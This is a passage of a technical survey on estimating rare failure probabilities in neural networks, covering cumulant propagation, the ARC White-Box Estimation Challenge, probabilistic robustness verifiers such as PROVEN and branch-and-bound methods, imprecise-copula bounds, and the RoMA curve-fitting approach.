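This version of the algorithm fails because cumulants in which the same neuron appears twice are much larger than the others. In a wide random network, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Its square is about $1/n$ and its cube is smaller still, so a series in powers of the covariance can stop after a term or two, and the error shrinks as the network gets wider. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width, so every term of the series matters however wide the network is.

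The low-rank shortcut of Macdonald and colleagues gives the ReLU of a standard normal variable a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. This error is as large in a layer of ten thousand neurons as in a layer of ten.

Wu and colleagues fix the problem with power cumulants. They treat the square of a neuron's output as a quantity of its own, expand the squared activation function separately, and recover the ordinary cumulants afterwards. For the variance they only need the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2$ under a Gaussian, which they can calculate exactly. In the example it is 0.5, and subtracting the squared mean, $0.399^2$, gives the correct 0.341. At third order they use

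$$\kappa(h_i,h_i,h_j) = \kappa(h_i^2,h_j) - 2E[h_i]\,\kappa(h_i,h_j).$$

The covariances on the right are between quantities from two different neurons, so a short series is accurate again.

Odd values of $K$ need one more correction. Suppose $K$ is 3 and some inputs make a whole layer more active than others. The squared values of any two neurons then tend to rise and fall together, so the fourth-order cumulant $\kappa(x_i,x_i,x_j,x_j)$ is slightly positive for most pairs. In the next layer's sums, these cumulants are multiplied by $W_{ai}^2 W_{aj}^2$, which is never negative, so around $n^2$ small terms add up instead of cancelling. Wu and colleagues therefore also track the total of these cumulants, a single number. At $K = 1$, the corresponding number is the layer's total variance.

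When they removed both corrections, the squared error stopped falling with width, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. Exact covariances between different neurons, as in Kuang and Lin's formula, matter much less in this setting. According to the error analysis by Wu and colleagues, the effect of these covariances shrinks faster with width than the remaining error.

### Accuracy against sampling

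For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error of the repaired algorithm falls as $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the width. At $K = 3$, doubling the width cuts the error by a factor of eight. To reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, Monte Carlo sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of $n^2$ operations each, so its running time is proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The factorized algorithm's running time is proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ faster. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a target $\varepsilon^2$ no larger than about $1/n^2$. For the ReLU, the evidence is experimental.

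Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples per network. In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized versions had a squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, sampling did better than the factorized versions at $K = 4$. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

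Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree when $L$ is large. Doubling the depth would then undo the gain from doubling the width, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow, deep networks, raising $K$ can make the estimate worse.

The comparison also counts only arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised.

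To test estimates of rare-event probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold at 3 in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They ran the factorized algorithm at $K = 3$ and gave sampling a comparable amount of computation, enough for 5,695 runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 0.00018. At probabilities 100 times lower, just under two in a million, the typical error of sampling is ten times the probability, while the error of cumulant propagation was under 30%. The algorithm outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than sampling could detect.

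These errors are averages over many random networks and do not bound the error for any one network, so the result is an estimate rather than a sound bound. It also has no counterpart to the exact binomial interval.

### An open contest on deeper networks

In mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest inviting outsiders to improve on the center's methods. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says these methods "break down as the depth grows". Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer over standard normal inputs. The program may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed number of operations. The score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the allowed operations used,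 with a minimum multiplier of 0.1, so lower scores are better.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) specifies networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget of 272 billion operations, enough for about 65,000 plain runs. The organisers supplied covariance propagation and mean propagation as baselines. Mean propagation is a variance-only method like Gast and Roth's. For an eight-layer network, AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas* gives about 2.7 million operations for mean propagation and 404 million for covariance propagation.

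*Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation* (pscamillo, 2026) found that covariance propagation's estimates for the last layer were too high by a nearly constant proportion. Across 100 networks, the best correction factor for that layer averaged 0.9916, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. The best factor was 1.000 at the first layer, where the Gaussian assumption is exact, and fell to about 0.992 with depth. Multiplying the estimates by this constant cut the squared error to about a third and also worked on networks not used to choose it.

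By the last layer, the neurons' inputs also had heavier tails than a Gaussian, with an average excess kurtosis (the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance) of 0.40 rather than zero. As the $\kappa_4$ term above shows, heavier tails lower the mean of a ReLU when its input has a mean within one standard deviation of zero, which is consistent with the direction of the bias. But the means in the last layer were about 3.2 standard deviations from zero, where the correction almost vanishes, and pscamillo could not derive 0.992 from the moments there. A second team independently found nearly the same constant. *predicting a network without running*, an entrant's overview of the first phase by jamesrahenry, reports that nobody had explained it by August 2026.

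Dependence between neurons probably accounts for most of the change in shape. If each neuron were the ReLU of a standard normal variable, summing 256 independent neurons with random weights would give an excess kurtosis of only about 0.03. *Everything we measured on the White-Box ARC Estimation Challenge*, a technical report by other entrants, attributes 96% of the departure from a Gaussian to such dependence.

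Tracking third-order cumulants did not help at this depth. pscamillo ran the organisers' own code at $K = 3$ on 12 networks and measured an average squared error of $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. Covariance propagation with the constant factor had an error of $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ with about one five-hundredth of the computation. An Edgeworth correction with the exact skewness and kurtosis of every neuron made the estimates worse, and replacing the approximate covariances with exact ones did not improve the estimates.

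For the same number of operations, covariance propagation and sampling are about equally accurate on these networks; jamesrahenry measured a ratio of 1.04. But the budget was more than 150 times what covariance propagation needs, and only sampling can use the extra operations, by doing more runs. Corrected covariance propagation scored $2.45 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for plain sampling.

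Better sampling improved the score further. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) ran each network on 66,048 fixed inputs that an algebraic construction spreads very evenly over a sphere. This scored $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$, 4.2 times better than plain sampling, even though it used the same inputs for every network regardless of its weights.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the best methods in the first phase were mostly variations of sampling, so the organisers used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep in the second phase to make cumulant propagation more competitive. This reduced the ratio $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64, which under the conjecture makes the error bound at $K = 3$ smaller by a factor of 512.

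The change did favour cumulants. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports a factorized $K = 3$ method that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard. Its squared error was $2.13 \times 10^{-8}$ with a quarter of the budget, more than 2,000 times lower than pscamillo's $K = 3$ result on the deeper networks. Part of that gain must come from 504aldo's refinements, so the comparison is not a clean test of the conjecture. The public scores in both phases are provisional, because the organisers base the prizes on networks that entrants have not seen.

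### Why the weights have to be random

Even on wide, shallow networks, these results depend on the weights being untrained. Random weights have random signs, which make most of the terms in a weighted sum of cumulants cancel. Suppose all weights have size $1/\sqrt{n}$ and all third-order cumulants in a layer have the same size $c$. The third cumulant of a neuron in the next layer is then a sum of $n^3$ terms of size $c/n^{3/2}$. With random signs, the sum is typically about as large as $c$. If the signs of the weights line up with those of the cumulants, the sum is $n^{3/2}c$, which for 256 neurons is 4,096 times larger. At fourth order the factor is 65,536, so the cumulants that the algorithm drops can grow the most.

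Training adjusts the weights until the network responds to particular combinations of features, so the signs are not random, and such a combination may not show up in the low-order cumulants. For example, four signals could each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, where the first three are independent and the fourth is their product. Any three of the four are independent, so all the second- and third-order cumulants between different signals are zero, but the fourth-order cumulant is 1. If a later part of the network switches on when an even number of the signals are negative, it is always on, but an algorithm that tracks cumulants up to $K = 3$ would estimate that it is on half the time. Raising $K$ to 4 fixes the estimate here, but not for the same construction with five signals.

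The Alignment Research Center ran into this problem with networks that have one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. For the worst choice of output weights, the low-order cumulants need not be the largest, so the center's researchers did not expect cumulant propagation to work for these networks and began developing a different method. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same problem when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights.

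The proposed remedy is to give the estimator information, or "advice", about which high-order dependences matter in a given network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a hoped-for procedure in which a program would monitor training, detect structure as it enters the network, and convert it into advice for the estimator. Developers could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure that has never appeared in any sample, and train the network to lower it. The estimator would still presume independence by default, but would revise that presumption when the training process gave reasons to. No such procedure exists yet for deep trained networks.

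The plan rests on a conjecture that, with suitable advice, an estimator that uses a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. The researchers had also hoped that such an estimator could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this stronger claim is false. They found estimators that achieve this improvement for several problems, including estimating the fraction of solutions to a random logical formula, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The weaker conjecture remains open.

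## Certificates for random input noise when inputs depend on each other

Variance tracking and cumulant propagation give estimates with no guarantee for any one network. An analyst who needs a guarantee can start from tools for worst-case robustness, which bound a network's output between two simple functions. *PROVEN* uses these functions to bound the failure probability with almost no extra computation. This bound is sound only if the analyst has described the input noise correctly, and the hardest part is describing how the inputs depend on each other.

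### From a linear bound to a probability

Let $g(x)$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of one competing class, so that the network keeps its answer against this competitor as long as $g(x) > 0$. Over a limited range of inputs, each ReLU lies between two straight lines. If a neuron's weighted sum $z$ stays between −3 and 2, for example, its output lies between 0 and $0.4z + 1.2$. CROWN, a widely used algorithm, puts such lines in place of every ReLU, working back from the output to the pixels. It arrives at a linear function that never exceeds $g$:

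$$g(x) \ge \sum_i A_i x_i + d \quad \text{if every pixel of } x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of the original image } x_0.$$

Let $\mu$ be the value of this lower bound at the undisturbed image, and let $N_i$ be the noise on pixel $i$. The noise changes the lower bound by $\sum_i A_i N_i$. In the worst case, every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, so a worst-case certificate requires $\mu > \varepsilon \sum_i |A_i|$.

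Random noise hardly ever does this. The network can fail only if the lower bound drops to zero or below, which gives

$$\Pr(g \le 0) \le \Pr\Big(-\sum_i A_i N_i \ge \mu\Big).$$

This step holds for any noise that stays within $\varepsilon$, whatever its distribution. The remaining problem involves only a weighted sum of pixels, which is much simpler than a neural network. With several competing classes, the analyst adds up their failure probabilities, which is valid however the failures depend on each other.

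*PROVEN* covers two kinds of noise. If the pixels are jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, their weighted sum with weights $A$ is Gaussian with variance $A \Sigma A^\top$, and its tail is easy to compute. If the pixels are independent and bounded, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the tail.

### Where independence enters

Write $S = -\sum_i A_i N_i$ and suppose that every $N_i$ has mean zero and stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. For any $\lambda > 0$, $S \ge \mu$ exactly when $e^{\lambda S} \ge e^{\lambda\mu}$. A positive quantity exceeds a threshold with a probability of at most its mean divided by the threshold (Markov's inequality), so

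$$\Pr(S \ge \mu) \le e^{-\lambda\mu}\, E\big[e^{\lambda S}\big].$$

If the pixels are independent, the mean of a product is the product of the means:

$$E\big[e^{\lambda S}\big] = \prod_i E\big[e^{-\lambda A_i N_i}\big].$$

This is the only line of the derivation that uses independence. Hoeffding showed that any quantity $W$ with mean zero and values between $-c$ and $c$ satisfies $E[e^{\lambda W}] \le e^{\lambda^2c^2/2}$. Here $c$ is $|A_i|\varepsilon$, so the whole bound is at most $\exp(-\lambda\mu + \tfrac12\lambda^2\varepsilon^2\sum_i A_i^2)$. The best choice is $\lambda = \mu/(\varepsilon^2\sum_i A_i^2)$, and the result is

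$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\varepsilon^2\sum_i A_i^2}\right).$$

(*PROVEN* also assumes that the noise is symmetric, which the inequality does not need.)

To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.0001, $\mu$ must be at least $4.3\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}$. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have weights of the same size $w$, the worst-case certificate requires $\mu > 784\,\varepsilon w$, while the probabilistic one requires only $\mu \ge 120\,\varepsilon w$. If the linear bound stayed the same, the analyst could certify noise 6.5 times as large.

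### Gains over worst-case certificates

The measured gains are much smaller. On MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, *PROVEN* certifies noise up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case analysis does. On ReLU networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the gain is 76.1% with two layers, 47.1% with three and 33.9% with four. A seven-layer CIFAR-10 network gains 10.6%. The figure of 32.8% that the paper gives for large networks is the best result for activation functions other than the ReLU. All these gains are averages over ten images, for a guarantee of 99.99%. This percentage is a lower bound on the probability that the network keeps its answer, so it is not a confidence level in the statistical sense. (The paper's account of the experiments limits the noise to the worst-case radius, and noise that small could never change the answer. This is probably a slip for the larger radius.)

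The gains are small because the linear bound loosens as $\varepsilon$ grows. It has to hold over a wider range, so the lines around each ReLU move apart, and the error builds up from layer to layer. On the four-layer network, lowering the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% raises the certified noise only from 0.01288 to 0.01295. A 5% guarantee requires little more than $\mu > 0$. At that noise size, the lower bound at the undisturbed image has fallen almost to zero, even though the network classifies that image correctly.

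Gaussian noise has no largest value, but the linear bound holds only within $\varepsilon$ of the image. *PROVEN* therefore limits the standard deviation to a third of $\varepsilon$, so that 99.7% of the noise falls inside. That figure is correct for one pixel, but with 784 independent pixels, the chance that all of them stay inside is $0.9973^{784}$, or about 12%. A strict bound would have to subtract the other 88%, which would reduce a 99.99% guarantee to about 12%. Setting $\varepsilon$ at 5.3 standard deviations would reduce the amount to subtract to about 0.01%, but the linear bound would then have to hold over a much wider range.

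### A change in brightness

If the network still has 784 equal weights, it
might fail when the noise adds up to more than a fifth of its largest possible total. If the pixels vary independently, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of failure to $e^{-784/50}$, about 0.00000016.

Now suppose the noise comes from a lamp that brightens or darkens the whole image, so all 784 noise terms are the same random number. If that number is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, it exceeds $\varepsilon/5$ with probability 0.4, more than two million times the bound. Each pixel on its own can have the same distribution in both cases, so an engineer who checked the noise one pixel at a time would find no difference.

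Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative when the pixels are independent. For independent uniform noise, the true probability is around $10^{-22}$, so the bound is too high by a factor of about $10^{15}$. However, this margin does not guarantee that the bound holds when the pixels are dependent.

Partial dependence is also enough. If a common shift accounts for a quarter of each pixel's range and the other three quarters vary independently, any two pixels have a correlation of only 0.1. The independent parts almost cancel in the sum, but the common shift does not, so the chance of failure is about 0.1.

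Dependence can also make a certificate too pessimistic. If half of the weights are positive and half negative, all of the same size, a uniform change in brightness cancels completely, but a shadow that falls only on the pixels with harmful weights does not. The effect of dependence therefore varies with how the noise pattern lines up with the network's weights.

The Gaussian version of *PROVEN* can represent a change in brightness because it accepts any covariance matrix. But the analyst has to know the covariances, and the calculation still relies on the pixels being jointly Gaussian.

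### Verifiers with tighter bounds

Later verifiers remove most of the looseness in the linear bounds. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, divide the input space into boxes. Their algorithm picks the boxes with the highest probability and bounds the network's output over each one with CROWN. If the bounds prove that every input in a box is safe, the algorithm adds the box's probability to a running lower bound on the probability of safety. If they prove that every input fails, it subtracts the box's probability from a running upper bound, which starts at 1. It splits any undecided box in two and repeats the process. Apart from rounding errors, which the algorithm ignores, the true probability always lies between the two bounds, and under mild conditions the bounds converge.

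One test of the algorithm used ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions based on five inputs. For one of these networks and uniformly distributed inputs, the algorithm placed the rate of unsafe outputs between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An exact method took almost nine hours to compute the rate as 1.43%. In a second test on ACAS Xu, the algorithm averaged 21 seconds per problem, compared with 33 minutes reported for an earlier verifier on faster hardware.

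Dividing the input space into boxes is practical with five inputs, but halving the range of each of 784 pixels just once would produce about $10^{236}$ boxes. *BaB-prob* therefore splits on neurons instead, separating the case where a neuron's weighted sum is negative from the case where it is not. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter with every split. The table gives the share of problems for which each method determined within two minutes whether the network keeps its answer under Gaussian noise with a probability of at least 95%. For *BaB-prob*, it shows the better of two versions.

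| Networks | Inputs | *PROVEN* | Boetius and colleagues | *BaB-prob* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Splitting inputs works best on problems with few inputs, while splitting neurons works best on problems with many. With few inputs, the size of the network can have little effect on running time. On a problem with four input variables, Boetius and colleagues' algorithm took about as long on a network of 10,000 neurons as on one of 10.

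Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also use boxes but choose the cuts more carefully. They run the network on random inputs, keep mainly those that narrowly pass or narrowly fail, and fit a regression tree to them. The tree divides the input space into boxes that follow the border between safe and unsafe inputs, and CROWN then checks each box. If the inputs are correlated Gaussians, the method rotates the boxes to align with the covariance matrix, so each box's probability is again a simple product.

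On nine ACAS Xu networks, this gave intervals for the probability of safety that were 0.015 to 0.076 wide, in less than seven minutes each. The intervals from ProbStar, an earlier method for ReLU networks, were 0.046 to 0.120 wide. Basic box-splitting, which always cuts the longest side of a box, did not finish within two hours, but Boetius and colleagues get better results with a different splitting rule. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues obtained widths from 0.08 to 0.65. They acknowledge that the amount of computation still grows steeply with the number of inputs in the worst case.

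Even the narrowest of these intervals is far too wide to support a claim of one failure in a million. A verifier would have to keep splitting boxes until the undecided ones had a total probability below one in a million.

Sampling can also tighten the bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a toy network with two inputs. Passing ranges from layer to layer gives outputs between −56 and 32, while the true outputs lie between −33 and 18.9. The paper's method runs the network on random inputs from the noise region, estimates every neuron's range from the results, and draws the lines around each ReLU over this narrower range. It certifies noise up to 3.31 times as large as *PROVEN* does, with at least 99% confidence.

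Marzari and colleagues say the approach does not rely on a specific input distribution. But its basic guarantee is about the fraction of randomly drawn inputs that fall outside the estimated ranges, so it depends on how the analyst draws them. Drawing uniformly from the noise region makes the pixels independent. For a neuron that adds up 784 pixels with equal weights, the largest sum among 10,000 such draws will be about 8% of the true maximum, while a change in brightness across the whole image can reach that maximum. Marzari and colleagues also use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to bound how far the true range may extend beyond the samples.

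### A Bayesian network for census data

All the box-splitting verifiers accept any input distribution the analyst supplies, as long as they can calculate the probability of a box under it. The verifier by Boetius and colleagues accepts independent inputs, mixtures of simple distributions, and correlated Gaussians, which it produces by adding a linear layer in front of the network. It also accepts Bayesian networks, which can represent many other kinds of dependence.

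A Bayesian network puts the variables in an order and gives each one a table of probabilities that depends on some of the earlier ones. With three variables, the joint distribution might be

$$\Pr(\text{sex}, \text{education}, \text{hours}) = \Pr(\text{sex})\,\Pr(\text{education} \mid \text{sex})\,\Pr(\text{hours} \mid \text{sex}, \text{education}).$$

Dropping "sex" from the last factor would mean assuming that working hours are independent of sex among people with the same education.

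Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to eight variables from US census data, including sex, age, education and weekly working hours. They then trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They wanted to verify demographic parity, which requires the rate of positive predictions in the disadvantaged group to be at least some fraction, commonly 0.8, of the rate in the advantaged group. Their algorithm determined whether the networks satisfied this property in under half an hour for up to seven input variables, but did not finish within the one-hour limit with all eight.

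The dependence between inputs can determine whether a network satisfies this property. Suppose a network ignores sex and predicts a high income for anyone who works more than 40 hours a week, as 50% of men and 30% of women do. The ratio is 0.6, so the network violates parity. If the analyst assumed that all inputs were independent, both groups would have the same distribution of working hours, the ratio would be 1, and the verifier would correctly prove that the network is fair under that distribution.

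A fitted distribution has its own errors. The eight variables have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values, several times the population of the United States, so most combinations cannot appear in the data. Their probabilities come entirely from the independence assumptions in the Bayesian network. The people who apply for a particular job or loan may also differ from the people in a census.

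If the fitted distribution puts a share $\delta$ of the total probability in the wrong place, any probability that a verifier computes from it can be wrong by up to $\delta$. An error of 0.01 hardly matters when comparing rates of 50% and 30%, but it makes an estimated failure probability of one in a million meaningless. A tighter verifier doesn't reduce this error, because the error comes from the fitted distribution.

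Repeating the verification under several distributions is a partial safeguard. An older fairness benchmark, which Boetius and colleagues also ran, uses one distribution with independent inputs and two Bayesian networks. If the verdict is the same under all three, it is less likely to be an artifact of how the inputs were modelled, although all three distributions could be wrong in the same way.

### Bounds without an exact distribution

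An analyst who does not know how the inputs depend on each other can calculate with the whole set of possibilities. Take two events that each have probability 0.01. If they are independent, both happen with probability 0.0001. If nothing is known about their dependence, the probability can be anything from 0, when each rules out the other, to 0.01, when they always occur together. In general,

$$\max(0,\, p+q-1) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p, q).$$

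The probability that at least one of them happens is much less sensitive to dependence. It lies between 0.01 and 0.02, and is 0.0199 under independence. Assuming independence is therefore most dangerous where a failure requires several unlikely events to happen together.

Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) extend this reasoning to a whole network in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*. They have to represent what the analyst knows about each input separately from what the analyst knows about how the inputs depend on each other.

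For a single input, the starting point is a probability box, a pair of curves that bound the unknown distribution function from above and below. Suppose an engineer knows only that a sensor's noise is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2. The chance that the noise exceeds 0.3 is then between 0.00135 and 0.067. A probability box gives such a pair of limits for every threshold.

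Probability boxes are awkward to add, so the method converts them into lists of intervals. A Dempster–Shafer structure assigns each interval a probability but doesn't specify where in the interval the value falls. For example, the noise might be between −1 and 1 with probability 0.99 and, because of a sensor glitch, between 4 and 5 with probability 0.01. Goubault and Putot propagated such structures through neural networks in earlier work. The new method uses interval belief structures, in which the probabilities can also be ranges.

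They model the dependence with copulas. The copula $C(u,v)$ of two inputs is the probability that the first falls in the lowest fraction $u$ of its values and the second falls in the lowest fraction $v$ of its values. If the inputs are independent, $C(u,v) = uv$. An imprecise copula gives a lower and an upper limit for $C$. An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence uses $\max(0, u+v-1)$ and $\min(u,v)$, the same limits as for the probability that two events both occur. An analyst who is sure that the inputs never tend to move in opposite directions can raise the lower limit to $uv$.

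### One step through a layer

Suppose that two inputs both have the glitch distribution above, with unknown dependence. A neuron in the first layer adds them up. The method forms every combination of intervals, adds their ends, and uses the copula to find limits for the probability of each combination. For two glitches at once, the probability is

$$1 - 0.99 - 0.99 + C(0.99, 0.99),$$

and since $C(0.99, 0.99)$ lies between 0.98 and 0.99, this is between 0 and 0.01.

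| First input | Second input | Sum | Probability, dependence unknown | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| −1 to 1 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 6 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 4 to 5 | −1 to 1 | 3 to 6 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 8 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If the neuron subtracts 7 and applies a ReLU, its output is positive only when both inputs glitch, which has a probability between 0 and 0.01. A second neuron that subtracts 2.5 from the same sum has a positive output when at least one input glitches. The last three rows together have a probability of at most 0.02, because the first row has a probability of at least 0.98. Adding the upper limits of those three rows would give 0.03, so the method compares the two limits and keeps the smaller one.

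The method also has to describe the dependence that the network creates between the two neurons. The second neuron is positive whenever the first is. The method records which combination of inputs led to which output interval, so it can calculate bounds on the new copula from the rows of the table.

The ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so if an interval runs from −1 to 2, it is unknown how much of its probability ends up at zero. The method therefore merges all intervals that start at or below zero into a single one starting at zero, which keeps the bounds sound but makes them wider. After the last layer, the bounds on the probability of failure hold for every input distribution consistent with the analyst's specification.

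### How wide the bounds become

Nobody has measured how well this works on a real network. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues prove that the method is sound but report no experiments and leave an implementation to future work. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. With ten intervals for each of five inputs, every neuron in the first layer has 100,000 combinations of intervals. A second layer that takes 50 such neurons as inputs would have $100{,}000^{50}$, or $10^{250}$. The researchers expect to need ways of merging intervals between layers, and each merge discards information.

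Some widths are easy to work out by hand in the example of 784 equally weighted pixels. The noise on each pixel is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and the network fails if the sum of the noise reaches a fifth of its maximum.

| What the analyst knows about dependence | Largest possible failure probability |
|---|---|
| The pixels are independent | 0.00000016 (Hoeffding's bound) |
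| The pixels are uncorrelated | 0.011 (a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality) |
| All pixels shift together | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |

The worst case, shown in the last row, is higher than the brightness change, in which all pixels move together. It arranges the pixels in pairs. With probability 0.8, every pixel lies between $-0.6\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and the two pixels in each pair add up to exactly $0.4\varepsilon$. The 392 pairs then total $156.8\varepsilon$, a fifth of the maximum. With probability 0.2, all pixels lie below $-0.6\varepsilon$. Each pixel is still uniform over its full range.

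No camera produces noise like this, and a bound of 0.8 is useless in practice. To get a better bound, the analyst has to use knowledge of how the noise arises to rule out some kinds of dependence. Showing that the pixels are uncorrelated would lower the bound to about 0.01. That result depends only on the variance of the sum, which an engineer can estimate from recorded images.

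## Fitting normal and log-normal curves to measured robustness

*RoMA* (Robustness Measurement and Assessment; Levy and Katz, 2021) needs only a network's outputs, whereas verifiers such as *PROVEN* need its weights. It runs the network on a thousand or more disturbed copies of one image, fits a normal curve to the confidence scores, and uses the curve to estimate the failure probability. Dependence between pixels or neurons is no longer a problem, because the scores already include its effects. The method instead assumes that the fitted curve matches the scores' distribution, including beyond the range of the sampled scores.

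### From confidence scores to a failure probability

RoMA does not count every wrong answer as a failure. Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when the network is unsure, so they count only mistakes in which a wrong label has a confidence above a threshold $\delta$, which they set to 60%. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Add $n$ random disturbances, each changing no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, to the image. The default is uniform noise.
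2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. Test whether these $n$ scores look normal. If they don't, transform them and test again. If they fail again, stop without an answer.
4. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and use the normal curve to find the probability that a new score stays below $\delta$.

The paper's example uses VGG16, an image network, and 10,000 disturbed copies of a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon = 0.04$. The scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so the threshold lies

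$$z = \frac{0.6 - 0.499}{0.059} = 1.71$$

standard deviations above the mean. Levy and Katz print 1.741, slightly more than their rounded figures give, and arrive at a robustness score of 95.9%.

This score depends heavily on the threshold. A wrong label with a confidence above 0.5 is always the network's prediction, and the mean is 0.499, so the network misclassifies about half of the disturbed copies. Under the usual definition, its probabilistic robustness at this image is at most about 51%. The example also doesn't need a curve, because about 400 of the 10,000 copies should exceed the threshold, and counting them would give the failure probability to within about 0.4 percentage points.

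### Testing the scores and transforming them

RoMA checks the fit with the Anderson–Darling test, a goodness-of-fit test. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ scores at or below $x$, and let $F(x)$ be the share that the fitted curve predicts. The test statistic is

$$A^2 = n\int \frac{\big(F_n(x) - F(x)\big)^2}{F(x)\,\big(1-F(x)\big)}\, dF(x).$$

The denominator is small at both ends of the distribution, so differences there count more than differences in the middle. Levy and Katz accept the scores as normal only if the p-value exceeds 0.15, meaning that more than 15% of samples from a normal distribution would deviate at least as much as the scores do. This is stricter than the usual limit of 0.05.

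Only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, fewer than 13%, had scores that passed. For the others, RoMA applies the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score $x$ with

$$\frac{x^\lambda - 1}{\lambda} \quad \text{if } \lambda \neq 0, \qquad \ln x \quad \text{if } \lambda = 0.$$

A value of $\lambda$ below 1 stretches out low scores and compresses high ones, which can make a lopsided distribution symmetric. The software chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the scores look most normal. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so RoMA can transform the threshold in the same way and compare the transformed scores with it.

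In the paper's second example, $\lambda$ is 0.534, and the transformed scores have a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The threshold of 0.6 becomes −0.447, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of roughly one in 10,000.

In two experiments with 1,000 copies per image, RoMA with the transformation returned an answer on 82% of queries when several noise sizes were used and on 90.48% when $\varepsilon = 0.04$. The transformation failed more often for very small and very large disturbances. Levy and Katz suspect that the scores in these cases are close to uniform, a shape that Box–Cox cannot make normal.

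### What a passed test establishes

A goodness-of-fit test can only provide evidence against a proposed distribution. A pass means that any deviations in the sample were too small to detect. Levy and Katz therefore overstate what the Anderson–Darling test shows when they write that it "guarantees the soundness of the computed plr scores", where plr stands for probabilistic local robustness.

The test catches many bad fits. With 1,000 samples, it would almost certainly reject a normal fit to data from a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. It is much weaker at detecting rare exceptions. Suppose that one disturbance in 10,000 triggers a confident mistake, and that all other scores follow a normal curve whose mean is six standard deviations below the threshold. About 90% of samples of 1,000 will contain no such mistake. RoMA would then report a failure probability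 of one in a billion, which is 100,000 times too low.

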